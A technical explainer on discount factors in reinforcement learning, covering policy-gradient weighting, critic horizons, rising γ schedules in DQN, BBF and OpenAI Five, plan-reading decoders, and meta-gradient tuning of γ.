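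The undiscounted total equals the discounted value of the starting state plus (1−γ) times the sum of the discounted values of all later states the agent visits. A reward at step i contributes γⁱ of its value through the starting state and 1−γⁱ through the later ones, so it is counted exactly once. A change of policy can raise this total by raising the values of the visited states or by changing which states the agent visits. The unweighted update accounts for the first effect but leaves out the second. In the example, it leaves out the fact that the action in the second state decides between +100 and −100.

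In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas limit their theorem to the plain update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates. The theorem does not automatically apply to complete algorithms, which reuse old data or add other terms. They also say that it remains unexplained why methods without the weight work in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the unweighted update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, the measure most researchers use to score their agents.

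### Values between two discounts

The relation between discounted values and the undiscounted total holds for any two discounts. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) turns it into a series that starts from the values at a low discount γ and approaches those at a higher discount γ′:

V_γ′ = V_γ + M V_γ + M² V_γ + …, where M = (γ′ − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹P

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. The first correction, M V_γ, is the sum of the low-discount values of future states, discounted by γ and multiplied by the difference between the two discounts.

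For an agent that earns 1 point per step forever, with γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, each term is 0.9 times the one before. The partial sums are 10, 19, 27.1 and so on, approaching 100. In practice the sum must stop after finitely many terms, so the number of terms is a setting that determines where the estimate falls between the values under γ and γ′.

### What the critic gains from a shorter horizon

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) looked for the practical benefit in experiments. They point out that the usual code, which discounts the critic but leaves the weight out of the actor's update, can be read in two ways. If the goal is the undiscounted return, omitting the weight is correct, since 1ᵗ = 1, and the error is the critic's discount. If the goal is the discounted return, the critic is correct and the error is omitting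 the weight.

They tested each reading on simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and each curve was the average of 30 runs. They tuned the learning rate separately for every configuration.

Under the undiscounted reading, the researchers trained critics at γ = 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score. PPO's critic normally learns from the sum of all later rewards in an episode, and a lower γ makes that sum less noisy by shrinking the contribution of distant, unpredictable rewards. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers switched to a critic with a less noisy target, which was one reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. This helped at γ = 1 in four tasks, but a γ below 1 was still better.

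Next they tried several additional actions at each state in the simulator and averaged the resulting targets for the critic, which should reduce noise further. At γ = 0.99 the extra samples did almost no harm, but at γ = 1 they significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. The critic had never trained on the additional next states, so it had to generalise to estimate their values. The drop therefore suggests that a critic generalises worse with γ = 1.

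The most informative test replaced γ with a fixed horizon H. The critic predicted the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards, so changing H changed the horizon without scaling down the noise in the target. To learn this sum, the network also has to learn the sums over every shorter horizon, with shared layers and a separate output for each. When the network had only these H outputs, the best H was usually below 1,024 steps, which is longer than any episode. Zhang and colleagues then trained all 1,024 outputs whatever the value of H, and used only the output for H. The full horizon of 1,024 steps was then almost always among the best.

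In this second version, the shared layers, which form the network's internal representation of the state, have to support long-horizon predictions whatever H is, so a shorter H can't simplify what they have to represent. The shorter H also lost its advantage, which suggests that the advantage had come from the shared layers. A calculation without sampling noise also supports this explanation. In a simulated chain of 100 states described by 30 random features, the error of the best possible fit to the true values grew with γ.

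Zhang and colleagues conclude that lowering the critic's γ biases the agent towards early rewards but reduces variance and makes useful internal features easier to learn. They don't claim that these features always become harder to learn as γ rises, and their evidence comes from one algorithm on a handful of robots.

### When the discounted return is the goal

To test the other reading, the researchers restored the missing weight and scored the agents by discounted return, for which the corrected update is right in theory. Ordinary PPO still beat the corrected version in 8 of 12 combinations of robot (Ant or HalfCheetah) and discount.

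Zhang and colleagues suspected that late steps help by training the network's shared layers, even though they hardly affect the discounted return. To test this, they built a network with two policy outputs on the same layers. One output controlled the robot and learned with the correct weight γᵗ. The other learned with the remaining weight, 1−γᵗ, and could influence the robot only through the shared layers. This version improved on the corrected one in all 8 combinations and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

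They then made the late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when γ = 0.95. This barely changes the discounted return, but an agent that weights all steps equally now learns from contradictory rewards. Ordinary PPO performed much worse than both alternatives in 10 of the 12 combinations. Dropping the γᵗ weight means assuming that all steps are equally important for learning. This helps when late situations resemble early ones but can greatly harm performance otherwise.

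### When the unweighted update still converges

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the unweighted update, although it isn't a gradient, converges to the best discounted return if the policy is a table with separate entries for every state. The proof assumes exact expected updates and some chance of starting in every state. The result doesn't contradict the example that ends at −99, because a single parameter controlled the policy in every state of that example.

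They also worked out which update is faster in the long run. When each state has a single best action and both updates use the same step size, the eventual error of the unweighted update divided by that of the correct one equals the average of a ratio over all states. The ratio for each state is its share of visits in the discounted weighting divided by its share in the plain count of visits, both under the best policy.

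For example, suppose the discounted shares of two states are 0.8 and 0.2 and the plain shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios of discounted to plain share are 0.89 and 2, which average 1.44, so the unweighted update ends up with 44% more error. If the two sets of shares are swapped, the average is 0.81 and the unweighted update ends up with 19% less error. Rarely visited states slow learning, so the update that gives them a larger share does better.

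For neural networks there is no such guarantee, but Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two update directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts their upper bound on the gap about tenfold. The bound contains constants that grow with episode length, so a γ that keeps the gap small in a short task may not do so in a long one. In their tests on two small grid worlds and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, the corrected and uncorrected agents generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the uncorrected agents sometimes learned faster.

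### The case that γ is not part of the task

The studies above all define the goal with one discount and examine what happens when the algorithm uses another. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the goal in continuing tasks should not include a discount at all. By the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists among all possible policies, but a network of limited size can't represent them all. Among those it can represent, one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others, in which case the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

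To compare any two policies, we need one number for each. Naik and colleagues consider the discounted value averaged over states, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) v(s′)

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Now average both sides over the states the policy visits. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average of v is the same number, v̄, on both sides. If r̄ is the average reward per step, then

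v̄ = r̄ + γv̄, and so v̄ = r̄ / (1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the higher average reward has the higher averaged value for any γ.

They illustrate the limits of this result with a repeated choice. Going left earns 1 point immediately, and going right earns 2 points on the fifth step. If both routes return to the choice after five steps, the values are as follows.

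| γ | Value at the choice: left | Value at the choice: right | Averaged value: left | Averaged value: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 2 | 4 |

The averaged value is higher for going right at both discounts. But common algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest value in the current state, so at γ = 0.5 they go left every time and earn half as much. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that for these algorithms γ changes the problem being solved. Their result removes γ from the objective they recommend, average reward, and does not apply to what an ordinary discounted agent learns to do.

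The result also depends on how we weight the states. If we average over starting states instead, the ranking of policies still depends on γ. Naik and colleagues reject those weights because an agent that runs forever may never return to its starting state. That argument is convincing for a controller that cools a data centre for years, but it doesn't apply to an Atari game, because the game ends. They accept the plain sum of rewards as the natural objective for such a game.

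### The case that γ is part of the task

Economists usually treat the discount factor as a fact about the person or firm whose decisions they study. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces this view to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a constant discount factor from the assumptions that people are impatient and that only the delay between outcomes, not the calendar date, matters to them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a model by Krusell and Smith that gives households different discount factors to reproduce the extreme concentration of wealth. Patient households save more and become richer. Changing γ in that model to make the computation easier would also change the households' preferences.

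Some tasks have a discount built in for other reasons. Dewanto and Gallagher list interest and a constant risk that the process stops. With interest, γ corresponds to a rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 5.3% at γ = 0.95.

A single discount factor may be too simple a description of time preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) contrasts a constant γ with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward t steps away is 1/(1+kt). With k = 1, 10 points now are worth 10 and 15 points one step later are worth 7.5, so the earlier reward is preferred. If both rewards are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth 0.91 and 1.25, and the preference reverses. With a constant γ, delaying both rewards equally never changes their relative weight.

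Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks which kind of discounting follows from rational preferences. The preferences are over prospects, each of which combines a state with a policy to follow from there, and over gambles between prospects. There are seven axioms:

- Asymmetry: an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
- Negative transitivity: an agent that does not prefer A to B, or B to C, does not prefer A to C.
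- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to the same course of events from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the following steps the same way before it takes an action as after.
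- Horizon continuity: following policy A for n steps and then policy B approaches the utility of following A forever as n grows.

By dynamic consistency, the agent's utilities before and after an action rank all later plans alike, including gambles over plans. Two utility functions that agree in this way can differ only by a constant and a positive scale. This gives

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

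where Π is the plan for the following steps. The constant R works as a reward and the scale Γ as a discount factor, so both come from the agent's preferences. But Γ can differ between states and actions, and it can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a later study of when rewards can express a goal, cites Pitis for the conclusion that a fixed γ cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational.

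Pitis gives an example of such preferences. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. If we fit rewards at γ = 0.9 to the low path and to the routes that jump down, the high path gets a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ below 1 fits the original utilities either.

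Another of Pitis's theorems weakens the case for treating γ as part of the task. For any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, there is a reward function that makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right utility. At γ = 0, that reward is the full long-run utility of each action. We therefore can't identify the true γ from the best behaviour, because a different reward can compensate for a different γ. The choice of γ still affects how imperfect policies are ranked, as in the cliff example, and trained agents are imperfect in practice.

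### Where the two views conflict

Pitis differs from Naik and colleagues on the axiom of horizon continuity. Average reward violates the axiom because it ignores any finite stretch of time. An agent that follows a good policy for n steps and a bad one forever after gets the bad policy's average, however large n is. Pitis describes the axiom as a mild form of impatience, and adopting it means assuming long-run discounting. The derivation then determines the form of the discounting, but it gives someone who thinks that only the endless future counts no reason to discount.

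For many tasks, the evaluation measure already shows whether γ belongs to the task. Pohlen and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 and compared their agent with earlier ones on the same undiscounted game scores. The comparison makes sense only if γ is a training setting. For a firm that discounts profits at its own interest rate, γ is part of the task, because a new rate would change the value of every plan the firm compares. The firm could still train an agent at a lower γ, for instance because data are scarce, and then evaluate the result at its own rate.

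## Raising the discount during training in Atari and Dota 2 agents

The simplest way to raise γ during training is to set a schedule by hand. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) tried this with DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate action values and learns Atari games from screen images.

François-Lavet and colleagues were motivated partly by the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can take one small treat now or wait and get two. Most children learn to wait when they are about 3 to 5 years old. The researchers suggest that both children and programs may learn better at first by pursuing immediate rewards.

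### Closing the gap to 1 by 2% per epoch

Their rule updates γ after every epoch of 250,000 steps:

γₖ₊₁ = 1 − 0.98(1 − γₖ)

The gap between γ and 1 shrinks by 2% each epoch, so the effective horizon grows by about 2%. Starting from γ = 0.95, the gap after k epochs is 0.05 × 0.98ᵏ. It reaches 0.01 when k = ln 5 / −ln 0.98, which is about 80 epochs or 20 million training steps, and by then the horizon has grown from 20 steps to 100.

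François-Lavet and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant γ of 0.99 on five games. The table gives the average of five runs after 20 million steps, using the best evaluation from each run.

| Game | Constant γ | Rising γ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | +64% |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | +50% |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | +18% |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | +12% |
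| Breakout | 363 | 356 | −2% |

Learning was faster in four games and about the same in Breakout. All the agents finished at γ = 0.99, so the difference comes from the lower values earlier in the run.

The Seaquest average is misleading, though. Two of the five runs with a rising γ scored over 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, which is worse than every run at constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that a low γ reduces exploration, so an agent can settle on a mediocre strategy and never see parts of the game. In Seaquest, a simple rule that increased the share of random actions got an agent out of such a strategy.

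Much of the advantage was also temporary. After 50 million steps, the lead in Q-bert had fallen to 8%, and the lead in Seaquest was gone. These later figures probably come from fewer runs. A run's best evaluation can't get worse with more training, yet both Enduro scores at 50 million steps are lower than the averages at 20 million.

The gains were larger when they also doubled the initial learning rate and cut it by 2% per epoch. This combination beat the standard settings in all six games they tested and raised the Seaquest score from 6,150 to 16,124. But they didn't test the falling learning rate with a constant γ, so we can't tell how much the discount contributed.

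The schedule also had to stop at 0.99. When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ keep rising in Q-bert and Seaquest, the network badly overestimated future rewards and the scores collapsed. At the same pace, γ would have taken another 114 epochs to reach 0.999. Pohlen and colleagues later used that value, but they needed extra measures to keep learning stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for agents that adjust a genetic algorithm's settings while it runs. Larger discount factors helped the agents plan far enough ahead but made learning less stable.

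### BBF restarts its schedule

BBF is an Atari agent designed to learn from very little play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) trained it on 26 games for 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of play per game. Its average score over the middle half of its runs was 1.045, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester.

To get this much out of so little data, the algorithm trains the network many times on the same stored experience, which can cause overfitting. So every 40,000 updates it resets the network's final layers to random values and moves its earlier layers halfway towards random values. Over the first 10,000 updates after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 steps to 333. At the standard setting of eight updates per step of play, a run has 800,000 updates, so this increase happens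 about 20 times.

Even after a late reset, γ drops back to 0.97, although the agent keeps its stored experience. The network has to relearn much of what it knew, and the schedule follows the condition of the network rather than the amount of data. The usual argument for raising γ over time, that the agent has more data later on, therefore can't be the whole reason here. Schwarzer and colleagues don't report a version in which γ rises only once, so it's unclear how much the repetition helps.

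BBF also lowers n, the number of rewards counted in its training target, from 10 to 3 while γ rises. The target adds up the next n rewards and then uses the network's own estimate for everything after them, with a weight of γⁿ. This weight therefore rises from 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, to 0.997³, or 0.99, so the target depends less on the network's estimates just after a reset than it does later.

Schwarzer and colleagues then removed the components of BBF one at a time. In 15 runs on each of the 26 games, the rising γ did better than a fixed one at both two and eight updates per step. At two updates per step, each component they tested also improved results on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark.

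Researchers still use BBF's discount settings. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) built an agent from five BBF networks and kept the raised discount. At two updates per step, their agent scored 0.96 and a single BBF network scored 0.84. The experiment tested the use of several networks, so it adds no evidence about γ.

A weakness of these schedules is that they raise γ at set times even if the agent has learned nothing. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) notes the same problem in a related practice for language-model agents, where developers raise the maximum number of interaction turns on a fixed timetable during training. François-Lavet and colleagues wanted an automatic way to adjust γ, and later methods do this by gradient descent.

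Starting with a low γ also requires some reward within the short early horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering γ isn't feasible when a task is long and rewards are sparse, as when an agent has to reach a distant goal.

### OpenAI Five's horizon in seconds

The largest experiment with a rising discount is OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which heroes also collect gold, buy equipment and destroy towers. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a copy of the same neural network and learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

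Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the effective horizon in game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and the network acts on every fourth frame, so the length of a step, T, is 0.133 seconds. A game takes about 20,000 steps. The usual Atari discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of only 13 seconds.

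The Dota 2 agents were trained to win, but a reward for winning alone would have come very late, so they also received smaller rewards for things that human players generally consider good. For example, each hero got 5 points for a win and 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected. This gave the agents something to learn from even when their horizon was short. In a small test without the extra rewards, an agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but much more slowly.

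The table shows how the horizon changes the balance between these rewards. The last column gives the amount of immediate gold that counts as much as a win ten minutes from now, ignoring other adjustments to the reward.

| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward ten minutes ahead | Equivalent gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 0.036 | 30 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 0.19 | 157 |
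| 720 seconds | 0.99981 | 0.43 | 362 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 0.49 | 408 |

With a horizon of 60 seconds, a Dota 2 win ten minutes away is worth less than one unit of gold received now, but with a horizon of 840 seconds it is worth about 400 units.

One of the adjustments works like a second discount. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more towards the end, so Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time that had passed. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a win ten minutes away has a weight of 0.49, and gold collected then has a weight of 0.29 relative to gold collected now.

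Even with a horizon of several minutes, the training method gives most weight to what happens in roughly the next 20 steps, or under three seconds, and relies on the critic's estimates for the rest. The long horizon therefore affects the policy mainly through the critic. For an agent that earns 1 point per step forever, the correct value is 1,350 at a horizon of 180 seconds and 2,700 at 360. After a sudden increase from 180 to 360 seconds, the critic's estimates would be half the correct size. Berner and colleagues usually spread such changes over one to three days.

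### Continuing a trained agent with a longer horizon

To measure the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took an agent they had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training separate copies of it with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. The 180-second run served as a baseline, because extra training can improve an agent even if γ doesn't change.

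Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest tested (6 and 12 minutes), though the gains shrank at the top of the range.

Berner and colleagues conclude that their method can learn which actions lead to rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. The table above suggests another explanation, and both could be true. A longer horizon gives winning more weight relative to gold and other small rewards, which brings the training objective closer to what the test measures. An agent could then win more often without planning any further ahead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the horizon but keeps the balance between rewards the same.

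They chose a skilled agent because they expected strong players to plan long-term and beginners not to. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a long horizon would have helped from the start of training.

### The schedule over ten months

OpenAI was already raising γ in an earlier version of the system, from 0.998 to 0.9997 (OpenAI, 2018). It reported the change as an increase in half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes. A half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon, so the horizon grew from 67 seconds to a little over seven minutes. The longest half-life in the original paper on PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI Five uses, was half a second.

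The main Dota 2 run began at the end of June 2018 and lasted ten months. The appendix of Berner and colleagues' paper describes a smooth increase in the discount horizon from 60 seconds to 840. They set the schedule by experiment rather than by formula, looking for points where improvement had stalled, trying new settings, and keeping or reversing them depending on the results. Each experiment was too expensive for a systematic search, and they don't claim their values are the best.

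In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, with a simpler discount schedule. The horizon started at 180 seconds and rose to 360 after about 20 days. The schedule included a later increase to 840 seconds, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before then. It went on to beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

The appendix therefore lists the rise from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important". Berner and colleagues also say that Rerun would probably have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the final value. Both can be true, since a setting can be unnecessary for reaching one level of skill and still help beyond it. Rerun's victory also doesn't show that 360 seconds is better than 840, because Rerun trained on the final version of the game and the network from the beginning, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than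 twenty major changes.

### Reading plans from the network's memory

We can't tell from a long training horizon whether the agent represents particular future events. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for signs of this in the network's hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next as a memory. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers, such as which enemy buildings a hero would help to destroy.

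A decoder needs a correct answer to learn from at every step. Raiman and colleagues calculated these labels backward from the event:

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, so an event k steps later gives a label of γᵏ. Training used slices of the game only 34 seconds long. For events after the end of a slice, the label was the decoder's own prediction at the end, discounted back to the current frame, much as the Bellman equation discounts later values.

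They tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play, counting a prediction as positive when it was above a threshold. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. Decoders using the hidden states of agents with more training could make correct predictions earlier.

In the first game against OG, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it.

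### Why 90 seconds and 14 minutes are different measurements

OpenAI Five's final discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, which gives an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes. That is about ten times longer than the plans that the decoders found, but the difference does not mean that the agent uses only a tenth of its horizon.

The decoders for buildings had their own discount factor, 1 − 1/900, which gives a horizon of two minutes and was meant to make them predict events that would happen soon. An event 30 seconds away has a label of 0.78, and one 90 seconds away has a label of 0.47. At ten minutes the label is 0.007, which is hard to distinguish from no event, so this method would be unlikely to detect a fixed plan for ten minutes later even if the agent had one.

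The threshold also limits how early a decoder can predict an event. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a decoder that assigned an event full probability could predict it at most 83 seconds in advance, and with a threshold of 0.25, at most 166 seconds. The range of 30 to 90 seconds therefore depends partly on how Raiman and colleagues designed the decoders.

The agent's γ applies to rewards, not to predictions of events. An agent can learn that a position is good because it tends to lead to a win ten minutes later, without representing any of the events in between.

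The decoders also can't fully separate a plan from a forecast. A hero standing near a weak tower will probably attack it, and a decoder can learn this from the current situation. The decoders even predicted which of the agent's own buildings the enemy would destroy, which can't be part of the agent's plan. A comparison with decoders given only the current game state would help, but Raiman and colleagues don't report one. The way predictions changed during games is stronger evidence of a plan. Berner and colleagues describe two heroes attacking a tower until enemies chased them away. The predictions that the heroes would help destroy it rose and then fell back to zero.

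Another decoder estimated the undiscounted probability of winning. Its estimates changed sensibly during the first game against OG, reaching 95% after the agent's team killed three enemy heroes in a row about 18 minutes in. So the hidden state can support predictions over more than one time span. However, training this decoder also slightly influenced the main network, which may have made the hidden state more useful for predicting the winner.

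### How the agent's play changed

Early in training, human opponents noticed that OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early lead, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, and when it was behind, it avoided fights and collected more resources.

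We would expect this kind of change from a longer horizon, but much else changed during the same months. For example, OpenAI more than tripled the number of parameters in the network and added new items and actions. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI said the agent gave up gold to gain control of the map, and took this as evidence that it was optimising over a long horizon. That observation is also only suggestive without an otherwise identical agent trained at a shorter horizon for comparison.

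Berner and colleagues also changed how much each hero's reward depended on its teammates. At a "team spirit" of 0, each hero received only its own reward, and at 1 the five heroes shared all rewards equally. They wanted full sharing eventually, because the team wins or loses together, but started the main run at 0.3 because individual rewards give a clearer signal about which hero's actions worked. In a separate test, 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Early in training, the heroes would have been partly selfish, although the developers never wanted the final agents to play selfishly.

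The horizon followed the same pattern, rising from 60 seconds to 840 during the main run, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's network. Changing γ doesn't alter the policy until the agent trains further. Throughout, the developers judged the agent by whether it won, and they made only minor changes to the rewards apart from increasing team spirit.

This shows that a network can keep its skills when its discount changes. It provides little evidence about whether the agent preferred a particular horizon at any stage, because the discount factor wasn't among the roughly 16,000 values the network received at each step, and nothing in the game let it choose the horizon used in its training.

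## Learning the discount by meta-gradient

OpenAI's developers chose each increase in γ by trial and error, and François-Lavet and colleagues raised γ on a schedule. Xu and colleagues automated the decision with an algorithm that adjusts γ by gradient descent during a single training run.

After each update to the agent, the algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have made the update better, and moves γ in that direction. The measure of "better" must not change along with γ, so the algorithm uses a second, fixed discount factor, the reference discount γ′, for this test only.

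### One update of γ

The procedure has an inner loop, which trains the agent, and an outer loop, which adjusts γ. In the inner loop, the agent collects some experience τ, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The learning algorithm calculates returns at the current γ and changes the network's parameters from θ to θ′:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ)

The outer loop then tests θ′ on different experience, τ′, using a meta-objective J′(τ′, θ′, γ′). The separate experience is there for the same reason as in Jiang and colleagues' cross-validation, since an update tends to look good on the data that produced it. The chain rule gives the effect of γ on the test result:

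dJ′/dγ = ∂J′/∂θ′ × dθ′/dγ

The first factor is the change in the test result for a small change in the new parameters. The second is the change in those parameters for a small change in γ. If J′ measures an error, the last step is

γ ← γ − β dJ′/dγ

where β is a small step size.

Suppose a critic has a single parameter θ, its estimate of the starting state's value, currently 2. In the first episode, the agent receives 1 point and then 10 points. At γ = 0.5, the return is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves θ a tenth of the way from 2 to 6, so θ′ = 2.4. The return grows by 10 for each unit of γ, and the updated estimate grows by a tenth of that, so dθ′/dγ = 1.

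In the second episode, the agent receives 1 point and then 9. At γ′ = 1 the return is 10, and the squared error J′ is (10 − 2.4)², or about 58. The derivative of J′ with respect to θ′ is −2 × 7.6 = −15.2. Since dθ′/dγ is 1, the derivative with respect to γ is also −15.2. A higher γ would have reduced the error, so with β = 0.001, γ rises from 0.5 to 0.5152.

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the second reward is +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the true value is 1. Suppose also that the critic's estimate is already 1. The estimate rises to 1.5 after a reward of +10 and falls to 0.5 after −10. In both cases a lower γ would have left the estimate closer to the true value, and γ falls by 0.001 on average.

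This example ignores that θ also depends on earlier values of γ. Xu and colleagues account for this by keeping a running record of past effects, which they can make fade at any rate. In their large experiments, they made it fade immediately, so only the effect of the latest update counted.

For an agent that chooses actions, the test uses the policy gradient. Its direction is

(g′ − v(S′)) ∇ log π(A′ | S′)

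where g′ is the return at γ′ after action A′ in state S′, and v(S′) is the critic's estimate. The bracket is positive if the action turned out better than expected. So γ rises if a higher γ would have made the policy more likely to take actions that do better than expected at γ′.

In practice the algorithm adjusts a number x and sets γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps γ between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is then 1 + eˣ, so equal steps in x multiply the horizon by nearly equal factors, which equal steps in γ do not. Raising x from 4.6 to 6.9 lengthens the horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000, and raising it by another 2.3 lengthens the horizon to about 10,000.

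### A separate γ for each state

To show what the method can learn, Xu and colleagues built a chain of ten steps that alternates between signal and noise states. Leaving a signal state always earns a reward of 0.1. Leaving a noise state earns a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There are no actions, and the task is only to predict the total reward.

The expected total from the start is 0.5, but the five random rewards give the actual total a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a single observed total is almost useless as a training target. The researchers gave each state its own γ and tested predictions at γ′ = 1. The algorithm learned a low γ in the noise states, which cut the return off there, and a high γ in the signal states, which let the return continue.

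Cutting the return also removes any 0.1 rewards that come later, so the training target is too low on average. The algorithm still cuts the return because this reduces noise. The low values of γ can't reflect a preference for early rewards, because the chain offers no choices and the test counts every reward in full.

In early trials on Atari games, using a separate γ for each state gave no significant benefit. The main experiments therefore used a single learned γ for each game, which changed during training.

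### Results on 57 Atari games

The researchers added their method to IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They trained a separate agent on each of 57 games for 200 million frames. The table gives median scores on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Test episodes begin either at a point taken from human play (human starts) or with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing (no-op starts).

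| Training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| Learned γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| Learned γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The values 0.99 and 0.995 are the fixed γ in the first row and the reference γ′ in the others. The setting λ controls how much the training target relies on the critic's estimates.

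Learning γ raised the median in all four columns, but a better fixed γ gave much of the same gain. On human starts, raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 percentage points, while learning γ with γ′ = 0.99 added 88.8. Compared with the better fixed value, learning γ added 56 points on human starts and only 18 on no-op starts.

The method also depends on giving the network γ as an input. Each change in γ makes the critic's estimates outdated, a problem OpenAI Five's critic also had. A network that receives γ can learn how values depend on it. Other researchers use the same idea to train one network on many discounts. Without γ as an input, the median score on human starts at γ′ = 0.995 was 183%, worse than with a fixed γ.

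The method needs no extra play because two batches of experience can swap between training and testing. It needs more computation, though, which slowed the system from 20,000 steps per second to about 13,000.

### The learned γ, the reference γ′ and the game score

These experiments measure reward in three ways. The agent's updates use the learned γ, which changes during training. The reference γ′ stays fixed and determines which changes in γ count as improvements. The researchers compared the finished agents by game score, which is not discounted.

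Xu and colleagues also used the game score to choose γ′, by training ordinary agents at four fixed discounts. On human starts, 0.998 reached a median of 208.5%, about the same as 0.995, but 0.999 reached only 114.9%. So someone still has to search for a good discount, but now the search is for γ′. They say that γ′ would ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, and that in practice this means picking reasonable values.

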